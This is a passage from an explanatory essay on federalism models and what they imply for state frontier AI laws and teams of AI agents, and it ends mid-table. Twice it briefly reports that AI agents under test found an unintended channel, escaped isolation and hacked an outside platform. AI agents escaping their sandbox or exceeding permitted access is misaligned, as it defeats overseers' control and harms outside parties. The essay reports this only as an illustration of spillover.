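# Designing AI governance hierarchies that stay coordinated at the top but allow competition below

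## What coordination at the top and competition below means

Federalism divides the power to govern between a common government and member governments, so that each has the final word on some matters. Its defenders have hoped it would bring peace, liberty and protection for minorities. They have also hoped that the common government would settle what affects everyone while the members compete and try out different policies on the rest. International regulators face a similar design problem, as do engineers who build teams of AI programs in which one program assigns work to the others. The balance is hard to keep, and federations tend to drift toward either break-up or a single central state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003).

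### One product, three state laws

American rules for frontier AI models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems, show the problem on a small scale. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). California adopted a law on frontier models in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All three apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and all three place their heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They also share a target, "catastrophic risk". This is the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon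 or by evading its developer's control. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), set the three texts side by side. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (disclosure statement); January 1, 2028 (safety framework and audit) |
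| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly audit by an independent third party | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A large company that offers one model nationwide has to satisfy all three. So far the burden looks modest. Latham & Watkins expects companies to meet most of the Illinois law's requirements, except the audit, with small changes to their existing compliance programs. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still describes an "emerging patchwork".

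The harms from AI cross state lines. Narayan (2026) recounts in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. If one state sets lax rules for developers, people in the other 49 bear part of the risk but have no vote on the rules. This is a spillover, a cost or benefit of one unit's choice that falls on other units. Benefits spill over too. An incident report to New York could warn officials everywhere, and Narayan proposes that states share such confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

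The case for a common rule is weaker for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or comfort, than for a model that can attack computers in another state, because the harm from a chatbot falls mostly on its user. New York and California both regulate companion chatbots, but California lets individuals sue, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. A mistake by either state mainly affects its own residents, and its legislature can correct it.

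### Centers, units and kinds of system

The center is the body or agent whose rules or decisions bind all the others. A unit is a member with some authority of its own. One government can be both. Illinois is a unit in relation to Washington, but it is a center in relation to Chicago because its frontier AI safety law bars local governments from regulating AI, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

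A center that wants common rules can choose how much freedom to leave the units below it. It can set a floor, which is a minimum standard that units may exceed, or it can preempt, which means displacing the units' own laws on the same matter. American politicians are still debating whether to preempt state AI laws. Suppose Congress required developers to report critical incidents within 15 days. New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline if the law were a floor, but not if it preempted state laws, because the 15-day deadline would then apply in every state. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into the statute and implied when courts infer it.

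Laws in California, New York and Illinois partly defer to federal standards. A state agency may recognize a federal standard as equivalent to or stricter than the state's own, and developers may then choose to follow the federal one instead. This option covers only incident reports in California and New York, but in Illinois it also covers safety frameworks and audits. State officials still decide which federal standards qualify.

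A federation differs from other large governments in who can change the division of powers. A constitution fixes the division, neither level of government can alter it alone, and both levels make law that binds citizens directly. Da Silva (2023), in *Federalism as an institutional doctrine*, gives the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany as examples, and France and Israel as examples of the unitary state, where one central body holds all final authority. A unitary state can look like a federation day to day because it may let its towns decide a great deal, but the national legislature can usually take that authority back at will.

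A loose alliance, or confederation, has an even weaker center. Its members can typically leave and can veto many decisions. The center typically has no tax base of its own, and it binds member governments but not their citizens directly. The thirteen American states formed a confederation under the Articles of Confederation of 1781, but its center was too weak to enforce law, organize defense or secure trade among them. Many scholars would call the European Union a confederation, though it has several features of a federation.

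A polycentric system has many seats of authority and no single body at the top. Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) defines it as a system in which many officials and bodies hold limited, fairly independent powers to make, enforce and change rules, and none has an ultimate monopoly on legitimate force. Ostrom was thinking of metropolitan areas with overlapping local governments, which reformers considered wasteful and wanted to merge. He answered that similar agencies may serve different needs, as the FBI and local police do. A federal system can also be polycentric, and Ostrom counted the American one, with its separation of powers, as an example. Another political scientist, McGinnis, warns against presuming that a polycentric system will produce an orderly outcome.

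New York's AI law came close to California's through this sort of mutual adjustment. The legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have barred the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million, according to *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the text near California's. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a case of the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. The two states got nearly uniform rules without a federal order, but nobody will now learn from New York how a ban on risky releases works in practice.

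### Three forms of competition

In exit competition, people, firms or tasks can move between units. When a family moves to the next town for better schools, it takes its taxes with it, which gives the first town a reason to improve. The pressure comes only from those who can move, and people with costly needs who can't move may end up worse off. The pressure also depends on how far each unit's law reaches. New York's AI law covers models that companies develop or operate in the state, so a developer that moved its offices to New Jersey but kept running its model in New York would still have to obey it.

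In yardstick competition, units compete because an overseer or the public compares their results, so nobody has to move. For example, a newspaper might print ambulance response times for two neighboring cities, leading voters in the slower one to ask their mayor for an explanation. California's early start could serve a similar purpose. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's experiment can offer real-world evidence for federal policy. Once the New York and Illinois laws are in force, officials will have three states' records to compare.

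A tournament is a competition in which the center picks a winner and rewards it or adopts its solution for everyone. A town that wants a new library, for example, invites several architects to submit designs and builds one of them. Congress would do something similar if it chose one state's AI law as the model for the whole country. Once the center picks a winner, the contest ends unless the center reopens it. Until then, contestants have reason to please the judge, whose taste in the library example may differ from that of the people who will use the building.

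All of this needs shared rules. Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren proposed the polycentric view of cities in 1961, and Ostrom later conceded that they had seriously neglected the general system of rules within which independent bodies adjust to one another. Exit competition fails if a town can forbid its residents to leave or shut out goods from neighboring towns. It also works better under a hard budget constraint, which means that each unit bears its own losses and the center will not rescue it. This condition also appears in the theory of market-preserving federalism. Without it, a town can borrow heavily to outdo its neighbors and leave them to pay part of the debt.

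Comparing states requires a common measure, which their AI laws do not quite provide. Under New York's statute, published by the State Senate, the 72-hour reporting period can start as soon as a developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California's bill requires a report within 15 days of the incident, according to a State Assembly analysis. If New York received twice as many reports as California, a reader could not tell whether models had caused more incidents there or New York's lower threshold had led developers to report more.

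Someone also has to settle disputes between the levels. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1861 that the power to decide between a federal government and a member should rest with "an umpire independent of both". Federations usually give this job to a high court, and many scholars think such courts tend to favor the central government.

### Centralization creep and fragmentation

Centralization creep is the gradual movement of powers from units to the center, usually in small steps. Opponents of the proposed US Constitution feared in 1787 that the center would slowly usurp the states' powers. Creep can happen without anyone planning it, because cooperation on one matter creates demand for cooperation on the next, and courts can expand the center's jurisdiction one case at a time. Each step may be sensible, so an observer has to check over several years who makes the final decision on a fixed list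 of matters, how much of the units' money comes with conditions, how often the center overrules a unit, and whether the units' laws still differ in important ways. The constitution is a poor guide, since its text may stay the same throughout. A single open transfer of one power, such as control of air traffic, is ordinary centralization and may be a good idea.

A system is fragmented when its units' rules or actions conflict or leave gaps, and no one has authority to settle the problem. Rules can differ without causing fragmentation. For example, a developer can meet both California's deadline and New York's by reporting to both states on the second day. The system would be fragmented if one state required developers to publish a document that another required them to keep secret, or if a dangerous incident fell under no state's law, and no court or legislature could step in. An observer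 can check whether one company could obey all the rules at once, whether any serious harm lacks a responsible authority, and whether some body could resolve a conflict. By those tests, the three frontier laws are a patchwork but not yet a fragmented system, because Congress and the federal courts can still intervene. Each of the two failures can also lead to the other. For example, a few well-publicized conflicts between units make a good argument for moving a power to the center.

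### Governments, teams of AI agents and AI regulation

Most of the theory and the longest record come from governments. Teams of AI agents are a much newer setting. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal in steps. It might search the web, run code, read the result and choose what to do next, while a simple chatbot would only write an answer. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. For example, a request for a market study may start one orchestrator and five workers, each covering one country. The team's topology is the pattern of who reports to, checks or talks with whom. A gate is a stage at which one agent can reject another's work or send it back.

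Here the orchestrator is the center and the workers are the units. If one worker changes a file that the others rely on, the damage is a spillover. If three workers write the same program and the orchestrator keeps the version that passes the tests, that is a tournament. Creep would show up as workers referring more and more small choices to the orchestrator. Fragmentation would show up as finished parts that do not fit together, with no agent able to reconcile them.

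The comparison with federations is limited because worker agents have no voters and no constitution, and an orchestrator can often stop or replace them at will. Many teams are therefore closer to a unitary state that delegates tasks. Ostrom took the idea of a "directed order" from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In such an order, a superior commands subordinates and in the extreme case could order one to destroy another. The topology that emerges may also differ from the designer's plan. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but they found a channel for communicating.

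In AI regulation, the units are again governments, and AI is what they govern. The United States, the European Union and China each have a central authority with real powers. There is no world government, so international AI governance relies on treaties, voluntary standards and bodies that members can often leave. Confederations and polycentric systems are closer models for it than federations.

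### What the evidence can establish

A formal model can prove what follows from its assumptions, for instance that competition serves residents well when they can move freely and one jurisdiction's policies don't affect others, but not that any real country meets those assumptions. Comparisons of countries show which arrangements and outcomes occur together, but they are weaker evidence about causes, because countries do not become federal at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to states that federalize to hold themselves together. These states had deep divisions to begin with, so if a secession movement appears later, that is poor evidence that local autonomy caused it.

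Policy records can show who tried what, in what order, and who approved it, though officials have more reason to document successes than failures. Studies of regulatory competition follow firms and rules after a law changes, and can sometimes isolate the effect on one industry. In experiments on AI agents, researchers can run the same task many times and change only the topology, which nobody can do with countries. The results hold for particular models and tasks, and the models change within months. Statutes and proposals show what someone ordered or intended. The Illinois audit duty begins only in 2028, so nobody can yet use it to judge how well such audits work.

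## Models of which decisions belong at the center

In 1972, the economist Wallace Oates gave the best-known answer to the question of which decisions belong at the center. His decentralization theorem compares a center that provides the same level of a public service everywhere with units that each choose their own level. Later economists asked what happens when the center can treat units differently but has to learn about them from officials with reasons to mislead it. They also asked which kind of organization can try out a reform cheaply.

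### Oates's decentralization theorem

The decentralization theorem assumes that a service benefits only people in the unit that provides it, that a unit can produce it as cheaply as the center could, and that the center has to provide the same level everywhere. Local choice then does at least as well as central provision, because each unit can choose the uniform level or one it prefers. It does better if units want different levels. The argument also assumes that local governments choose what is best for their residents.

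Suppose two states each set a safety rule with a strictness from 0 to 10. The first state's ideal is 2 and the second's is 8. Each state's loss is the square of the distance between its rule and its ideal. If each state chooses for itself, neither loses anything. A uniform rule of 5 gives each state a loss of 9, or 18 in total, and any other uniform rule gives a larger total. If the ideals were 4 and 6, the best uniform rule would give a total loss of only 2. Wallis and Oates (1988), in *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, argue more generally that the case for local choice is weak where desired levels differ little.

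**Spillovers.** The theorem fails when benefits or costs cross borders, because a unit counts only what its own residents gain. Suppose a town can build a park for $10 million. The park would be worth $7 million to its residents and $5 million to people in the next town, so it is worth building, but the town would lose $3 million on it. A national government could take over parks, or it could leave the decision with the town and pay part of the bill. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) discusses the second remedy, called a matching grant, in which the center's share of the spending rises with the spillover. If the center paid five-twelfths of the cost, which is the outsiders' share of the benefit, the town would pay about $5.8 million for a park worth $7 million to it.

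In a two-community model without such grants, reviewed by Agrawal and colleagues, local choice does better when spillovers are weak and central provision does better when they are strong. But larger spillovers can also shrink the center's advantage. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) describes how this can happen when local units spend more on public services than a center would, since larger spillovers let residents benefit more from their neighbors' spending. In some models, communities solve the problem without a center. In one by Wellisch, they voluntarily pay one another to prevent unwanted migration and end up providing services efficiently. Agrawal and colleagues think such results may be idiosyncratic exceptions.

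**Savings from scale.** A small town cannot justify a zoo or a specialized museum, because these cost a great deal to provide at all, however few people use them. Scale and spillovers together help explain why American state governments took over so much road building once cars arrived. Their share of state and local highway spending rose from 2% in 1902 to 55% in 1952, according to Wallis and Oates. But savings from scale often apply to only part of a task, so they can justify sharing a facility without justifying a common rule. If our two states each need a laboratory to test products, they would save money by sharing one, and it could still test against a standard of 2 for one state and 8 for the other.

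The most disputed assumption is that the center treats every unit the same. Without it, a center that knew what each unit wanted, and was free to act on it, could copy every local choice and also correct for spillovers, so it would never do worse than the units. In his 1972 book, Oates dealt with this possibility by defining a center that varied its services by unit as, in economic terms, already a federal system. The Canadian economist Albert Breton finds this unconvincing. In *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, he points out that Canada's federal government runs different fisheries policies on its two coasts, and that its health law sets minimum standards but otherwise leaves the provinces free. French prefects adapt national policies to local conditions. People also want some uniformity, for example in the right to a passport.

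In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002), Oates later defended the uniformity assumption as a description of how centers tend to behave, for two reasons. A central agency has trouble finding out what people in each place want, and even if it knew, voters would press it to treat every place equally. Politics can also distort a center's choices when a majority in the national legislature favors its own districts. Breton's examples show that uniformity is only a tendency, so anyone using the theorem has to check how uniform a given center would be.

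A center that wants some uniformity can also set a minimum and let local governments add to it. *Tobin Meets Oates* studies people who dislike inequality in a particular service, such as schooling, and also care about the level they receive themselves. For a range of such preferences, a central minimum with local additions is more efficient than the other systems in the analysis. Similarly, *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (2016), which examines proposals for an EU tax, notes that spillovers from taxation may call for central tax rules. Such rules can leave the taxing itself to the member states.

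### Coordinated but different policies

The two states can also show what a center could achieve without uniformity. Suppose firms operate in both states and pay more the further apart the rules are. If x₁ and x₂ are the two rules, the total loss is

(x₁ − 2)² + (x₂ − 8)² + c(x₁ − x₂)²

where c measures how costly a mismatch is. Under a uniform rule of 5, there is no mismatch and the loss is 18, as before. Under full autonomy, with each state choosing its ideal, the rules are 6 apart and the loss is 36c. The two arrangements tie when c = 0.5.

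A debate between those two options would miss a much better one. At c = 0.5, rules of 3.5 and 6.5 leave each state 1.5 from its ideal, which costs 2.25 twice, or 4.5. The rules are now 3 apart, so the mismatch costs another 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. The total is 9, half the loss under either alternative. In general, the best pair of rules loses 36c/(1 + 2c), which is less than both 18 and 36c for every positive c:

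| Cost of mismatch, c | Full autonomy | Uniform rule | Best pair of rules | Loss under the best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 18 | 2.5 and 7.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 18 | 3.5 and 6.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 72 | 18 | 4.4 and 5.6 | 14.4 |

To find these rules, the center must know both ideals, how much harm a mismatch causes, and how much each state loses when its rule moves away from its ideal. It also needs the legal power and political will to tell two states to follow different rules. To set a uniform rule, the center needs to know only the average of the two ideals, which is 5. It would choose the same rule if the ideals were 4 and 6.

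The states might also get close to the best result without a center. Full autonomy leads to a loss of 18 only if each state completely ignores the mismatch. If each bears half the loss from the mismatch and knows the other's ideal, the first state moves up to 3 and the second moves down to 7. Neither gains by moving further, and the total loss is 10. A center could reduce that loss by at most 1, and only with accurate information.

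### Why local officials exaggerate

If the center asks the states for their ideals, each has a reason to lie. If the center believes the reports and the second state truthfully reports 8, the first minimizes its own loss by reporting 0.8 instead of 2. The center then sets rules of 2.6 and 6.2. The first state's loss falls from 4.5 to 3.6, but the total rises from 9 to about 10.1. If both exaggerate until neither can reduce its own loss further, they report 0.5 and 9.5, and the total loss reaches 11.25, more than the 10 they would lose with no center.

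A sensible center would expect this and discount what it hears. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models this situation in a company with two divisions, where the losses have the same form as in the example. Each division's manager knows local conditions that nobody else can observe. Under centralization, both managers report to headquarters, which wants the highest total profit and makes both decisions. Under decentralization, the managers report to each other and each makes one decision. In both cases, managers can report anything without direct penalty, and nobody can verify what they say.

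Managers in this model report only a range within which their conditions lie, because nobody would believe an exact figure. The ranges are wider for conditions further from the average, where managers are most tempted to exaggerate. If headquarters makes the decisions, less information gets through when mismatches do more harm, because headquarters leans harder toward a compromise and managers exaggerate more to pull it their way. If managers decide for themselves, more information gets through as mismatches do more harm, because each pays more attention to what the other plans to do and so has less need to exaggerate.

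The paper's formulas give the following figures for managers who care only about their own division. Each figure is the share of the initial uncertainty about local conditions (measured by the variance) that remains after the reports.

| Cost of mismatch, c | Managers report to headquarters | Managers report to each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% |
| 8 | 13% | 16% |
| Unlimited | 14% | 14% |

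Each manager knows their own conditions perfectly. Headquarters does not, but it is always better informed about them than a fellow manager is. This advantage shrinks as coordination becomes more important.

Which arrangement does better depends on how selfish the managers are as well as on c. A manager puts weight w on his own division's profits and the rest on the other division's. At w = ½ he cares equally about both and has no reason to lie, so the two arrangements do equally well. If w is between ½ and 17/28 (about 61%), decentralization does better however costly a mismatch is. Above that range, centralization does better only if mismatches are costly enough. For completely selfish managers, the formulas imply that this happens above roughly c = 0.39. At c = 0.5, centralization's advantage is only 2% of the average loss, so a modest fixed cost of running a headquarters could reverse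 the result.

So the importance of coordination is not enough to justify a central decision. This result depends on the model's assumption that headquarters cannot commit in advance to how it will respond to managers' reports. If it could, centralization would do at least as well as decentralization. The result also depends on symmetry between the managers. If one decides first and the other has to adapt, the first stays closer to his own preference. Centralization then does better for any degree of managerial selfishness once mismatches are costly enough, although at any given cost decentralization still does better if the managers are nearly impartial.

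General Motors is a similar case. Before 1918 its division managers received a share of their own division's profits, however the company as a whole performed, and some could gain by acting against the company's interests. The company later tied bonuses to the profits of both the division and the whole firm. In 1923 it also set up a committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas while keeping control of their own work. Alfred Sloan, who ran the company, thought the bonus plan had done almost as much as the system of coordination to make decentralization work. His account fits the model, but it covers only one company and comes from its own president.

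Governments have fewer such tools. A governor answers to the voters of one state, so w is probably close to 1, and governors get no bonus when neighboring states do well. The model therefore supports autonomy for states less strongly than autonomy for divisions in a well-run company, at least where mismatches do a lot of harm.

### M-form and U-form organizations

A center also has to decide how to divide work among its units, which affects how easily it can experiment. *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2006) compares two ways of doing this. In an M-form (multidivisional) organization, each unit does everything needed for one product or region. In a U-form (unitary) organization, each unit performs one function for all products or regions.

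A truck maker with two models, A and B, needs an engine and a body for each, which makes four tasks. In the M-form, one manager handles the engine and body of model A, and another handles those of model B. In the U-form, one manager handles both engines and another handles both bodies.

Two kinds of coordination are then necessary. Attribute matching means making the parts of one product fit together, since a truck will not run if its new engine does not fit the body. Attribute compatibility means getting similar parts to work alike across products, for example by using the same transmission in both trucks. If that fails, the trucks still run but cost more to make. The M-form makes matching easy because one manager sees both parts. The U-form makes compatibility easy but leaves matching to a top manager who depends on messages from below. The model assumes everyone is honest, but messages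 can still go wrong, for example because engineers and marketing staff use words differently.

A reform in the model goes through these steps:

1. In each period the top manager receives a new plan, which is good with probability p. A good plan works equally well for both products.
2. Unforeseen problems arise when managers carry it out, and someone has to match the parts again. Learning to do so costs money. The M-form has to train two managers and the U-form only one.
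3. In the M-form, matching always succeeds, though poor compatibility may reduce the gain at first. In the U-form, it succeeds only if the messages about both functions are right. If each is right with probability q, the chance is q².
4. A good plan with successful matching raises output permanently. A bad plan, or a failure to match, lowers output for that period, and the organization tries a new plan in the next one.

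The M-form can also try a plan in unit A and extend it to unit B only if it works. Unit B carries on as before during the trial, so a bad plan does half the damage, and the organization never has to train B's manager in a plan that failed. The U-form doesn't get this benefit from changing one function first. If it introduces new engines and keeps the old bodies, it has to match new engines to old bodies in both trucks, then match them again when the new bodies arrive. The trial changes both trucks, so neither remains as a safe fallback. Qian and colleagues prove that this kind of trial always does worse than changing everything at once.

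The U-form could instead test a new engine and body on truck A alone. This can be better than a full rollout when success is unlikely, but it requires just as much training. The same production line may also make both engines, and the top manager would have to run the old system while matching the parts of the new one.

The table below applies their formulas to an organization whose current output is worth 100 per period. Training two managers also costs 100, a payoff one period later is worth 90% as much, and there are no compatibility problems. The figures are long-run average payoffs per period, and doing nothing yields 100.

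| Chance that a plan is good | M-form, one unit first | M-form, both units at once | U-form, perfect messages | U-form, each message 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 115 | 32 | 82 | 57 |
| 60% | 573 | 560 | 610 | 485 |
| 80% | 764 | 780 | 830 | 663 |

With a 12% chance of success, only the M-form's small trial is better than doing nothing. At 80%, waiting for a trial wastes time, so the M-form should reform both units at once. The U-form wins in the last two rows if messages are 100% reliable but loses in both if they are 90% reliable.

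The M-form does better when reforms are risky, communication with the top is poor, compatibility matters little and training is cheap. The U-form does better when reforms are likely to work and messages are reliable, especially if training is expensive. The U-form does worse as complexity rises, because every function has to send an accurate message. If each message is 95% reliable, all of them are right about 90% of the time with two functions but only about 60% with ten.

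Qian and colleagues compare the Soviet Union to a U-form, with a ministry for each industry, and China to an M-form, with fairly self-contained regions. The Soviet planning agency handled about 12 million planning indicators, while its Chinese counterpart never handled more than 1,000. Changing grain production in the Soviet Union involved at least seven ministries. Qian and colleagues read China's farm reforms, which began in a few counties, as the kind of small trial their model predicts. The Soviet Union did better in steel, where they judge innovation to have been safer. Its steel output grew from 14.5 million tons to 102 million in the 20 years from 1947, while China's grew from 13.3 million to 61.6 million from 1969 to 1989. These comparisons illustrate the model but hardly test it, because the two countries differed in many other ways and Qian and colleagues inferred how risky each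 reform was without measuring it.

Two of the assumptions matter a great deal for governments. The first is that all the managers share one goal, so no region waits for others to take on the burden of a trial and none hides a bad result. The second is that the units are self-contained. This holds for school curricula, which one state can change without affecting other states' schools. But a state that changes its rules for a frontier AI model may change the product everywhere, because the developer offers one model nationwide. In that case, no unaffected state remains to fall back on or compare with.

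### From conditions to cases

These models identify which facts matter, including some that are easy to overlook. In Alonso and colleagues' model, whether a central decision is better depends on both spillovers and how much officials care about other units. Only data can show how often a model's conditions hold, and the important quantities are hard to observe. In 2008 Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that tested their predictions, although they described one that could check whether firms with more selfish division managers are more likely to centralize after a new technology makes coordination more valuable across an industry.

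Oates's theory is easier to test because it concerns things that governments record, such as spending, population and land area. Wallis and Oates predicted from it that larger American states would leave more to local governments, and they assembled data going back to 1902 to check. Even a clear pattern would show that governments tend to act in line with the theory's recommendations, but not that residents are better off when they do. Oates regarded the theory as a source of guidelines rather than absolute rules, since a service that is local in one country may be national in another.

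One could begin to measure the conditions by looking at New York's and California's different deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Developers could estimate how much more it costs them to follow two deadlines instead of one. If the added cost is small, all of these models imply that the states should keep their own deadlines, unless late reports in one state put people in another at risk. Finding out how strongly each state prefers its own deadline would be harder, because the officials who know have a reason to exaggerate.

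## Models of when competition between units helps or harms

People asked what public services they want have a reason to mislead, much like division managers reporting to headquarters. Someone who pretends not to value a new park may pay less for it and can still enjoy it once it exists. The economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had concluded that, for this reason, no market could set the right level of spending on such services. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that their argument holds for national services but need not hold for local ones, because families show what they want when they choose where to live.

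### Tiebout sorting

In Tiebout's model each town offers a fixed bundle of services and taxes, and each household moves to the town whose bundle suits it best. He compared this to a shopping trip. A family that wants good schools moves to a town that taxes and spends heavily on them, and a retired couple moves somewhere cheaper. No official has to find out what either of them wants. The model rests on seven assumptions:

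1. Households can move freely and will go wherever their preferences are best met.
2. They know how towns differ in taxes and spending.
3. There are many towns to choose from.
4. Jobs do not tie anyone down. Tiebout suggested imagining that everybody lives on dividends.
5. One town's services neither help nor harm another town.
6. Each bundle has an ideal town size, at which the cost per resident is lowest, because something such as land is in fixed supply.
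7. Towns below their ideal size try to attract residents, towns above it try to lose them, and the rest try to stay as they are.

Tiebout illustrated the sixth assumption with a town whose 13,000 residents need 500 yards of beach and have 600. The town cannot double its population, because it would then be 400 yards short. Anyone else who wants the same bundle has to find a similar town or settle for second best, so the match improves as the number and variety of towns grow. With unlimited towns everyone could find an exact match, but each person might then need a separate town, and Tiebout dismissed this case as not even a first approximation of reality.

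Nechyba (2007), in *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States*, compares the result to the first welfare theorem, which holds that under ideal conditions a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. He adds that officials who run a town wastefully lose out to better-run towns, as wasteful firms do in a competitive market, and that new towns may form to serve people whose tastes no existing town meets.

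Tiebout knew that real people are neither fully informed nor fully mobile, but they may not all need to be. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of informed movers can create enough pressure to benefit everyone, just as a few careful shoppers can keep a store's prices down. But the other residents benefit only if they want the same things as the movers. If most movers are well-paid parents, towns have much more reason to improve schools than clinics for the poor.

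The fourth assumption has also become harder to defend. Schragger (2019), in *Federalism, Metropolitanism, and the Problem of States*, reports that the twenty largest American city-regions produce almost 52% of national output, and argues that this concentration undermines a view of federalism built on fully mobile capital and labor. A software firm that depends on the engineers in one city cannot easily leave for a state with lower taxes.

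Tiebout briefly discussed spillovers between towns, such as when a town benefits from its neighbor spraying trees against Dutch elm disease or suffers from its neighbor's lax law enforcement. He thought some form of integration might be necessary where such effects are large, and gave state police and the FBI as examples. He was more skeptical of mergers meant only to save money. If a metropolitan police force costs less but gives one suburb less protection than before, one cannot conclude on economic grounds alone that the merger is an improvement.

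### The five conditions of market-preserving federalism

Early work on Tiebout's idea paid little attention to politics. Hills suggests in *Federalism and Public Choice* that this may be because the work grew out of public finance. The theory of market-preserving federalism starts from the possibility that mayors and governors want re-election, bribes or jobs for their allies. A government strong enough to enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate what people earn from them, so investors need some assurance that it won't. Weingast (1995) argued in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that federalism helped provide this assurance in England and the United States.

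A division of powers restrains the center, while competition restrains the units. If one state imposes a costly monopoly on its residents, firms elsewhere can undersell its producers, and its workers and investors can leave. Weingast (2007), in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, lists five conditions that such a system has to meet:

| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Weingast's example |
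|---|---|---|
| Levels of government, each with a defined scope of authority | The system is not a federation | – |
| Units have the main authority over their local economies and services | Units cannot adapt policies or compete | Mexico in much of the late 20th century |
| The center maintains a common market in which goods, labor and capital can move | Units protect bad policies by shutting out rivals | India's internal trade barriers |
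| Every government faces a hard budget constraint | Units overspend and subsidize failing firms | Argentina in the 1980s and Brazil in the 1990s, where rescues fed hyperinflation |
| The center cannot change the division of authority on its own | The center can punish units that act independently | A Mexican president who removed more than half the governors in six years |

Trade barriers between units do harm beyond the lost trade, because they make each unit something like a small national government, able to exploit firms and consumers who cannot go elsewhere. In *Federalism, Chinese Style*, Weingast, Qian and Montinola predict that without a common market some units will promote markets while others, especially those that would do badly in open competition, will put up barriers. They expect these barriers to weaken as the closed units see what markets achieve elsewhere.

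The same paper shows how much a hard budget constraint can matter within one country. Chinese townships and villages owned many firms but could neither print money nor block outside competitors. In 1989 about three million of these firms went bankrupt or were taken over by other township and village firms, while the state bailed out almost all loss-making state-owned enterprises. The hard budget condition also covers control over money, because units that can create credit each have a reason to borrow too much and leave everyone to bear the resulting inflation.

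A unit also needs to keep much of the revenue its policies generate. Suppose a province spends 50 on a road that raises tax revenue by 100. If it keeps the revenue, it gains 50. If the revenue goes into a national pool that 23 provinces share equally, it gets back about 4 and loses about 46, so it has no financial reason to build the road. Weingast reports that Chinese provinces kept on average 89% of additional revenue between 1981 and 1992. In Russia, a city lost about 90% of any extra revenue it raised because the regional government cut its transfers. Weingast doubts that the share of revenue kept explains long-term growth by itself.

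### Why mobile capital may not discipline politicians

The five conditions are hard to check. Weingast treats each as either met or unmet. He counts India under the Congress party as having had a hard budget constraint, yet he also writes that India has long transferred more money to states with larger deficits, which softens the constraint. He calls 18th-century England federal in practice though not in law. If analysts can decide such cases after they know which countries grew rich, the theory becomes hard to refute.

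Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman raised a more basic objection in 1997, that mobile capital need not discipline politicians. In a passage quoted in Ballotpedia's *Market preserving federalism*, they argue that under a range of plausible conditions federations will not behave as Weingast predicts, and that further decentralization may then reduce efficiency. In *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?* (2005), Cai and Treisman note that even scholars who consider this discipline harmful have assumed it exists.

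Competition between units can fail because they start from unequal positions. Suppose any local official can either collect favors worth 2 a year or give them up and attract investment, which brings in 3 if the unit has a port but only 1 if it lies far inland. Only the port's official has reason to govern well. If investors could not leave the inland unit, honest government there might encourage enough local investment to bring in 2.5, more than the favors. In that case mobility has made the inland official's behavior worse, because the investment that good policy would have produced inland now goes to the port.

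Even when units compete, they can exploit people whose assets are immobile, as Somin (2014) points out in *Libertarianism and Federalism*. A factory's owner can move its machines to another state, but not its land. Competition also gives officials a reason to offer whatever firms value, which may harm the firms' neighbors. A firm choosing between two states might prefer secure contracts and good roads, or it might prefer a local monopoly and lax inspections. Officials also face pressures other than exit. In China, for example, they compete for promotion.

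### A race to the bottom

A small example shows when competition leads units to adopt rules that leave them all worse off. Two units each choose a strict or a lax rule for an industry. A lax unit takes business worth 3 from a strict rival, but its rule also causes harm of 4, of which a share s falls on the other unit. If both are strict, neither gains or loses. If both are lax, neither takes business from the other, and each suffers harm of 4, part from its own rule and part from its neighbor's.

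Going lax brings a unit 3 and costs it 4(1 − s), since it ignores the harm to its neighbor. It therefore pays when 3 > 4(1 − s), or s > 0.25. This holds whatever the rival does, because a unit with a lax rival can win back the business worth 3 by going lax too. With s = 0.5, one unit's results are:

| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
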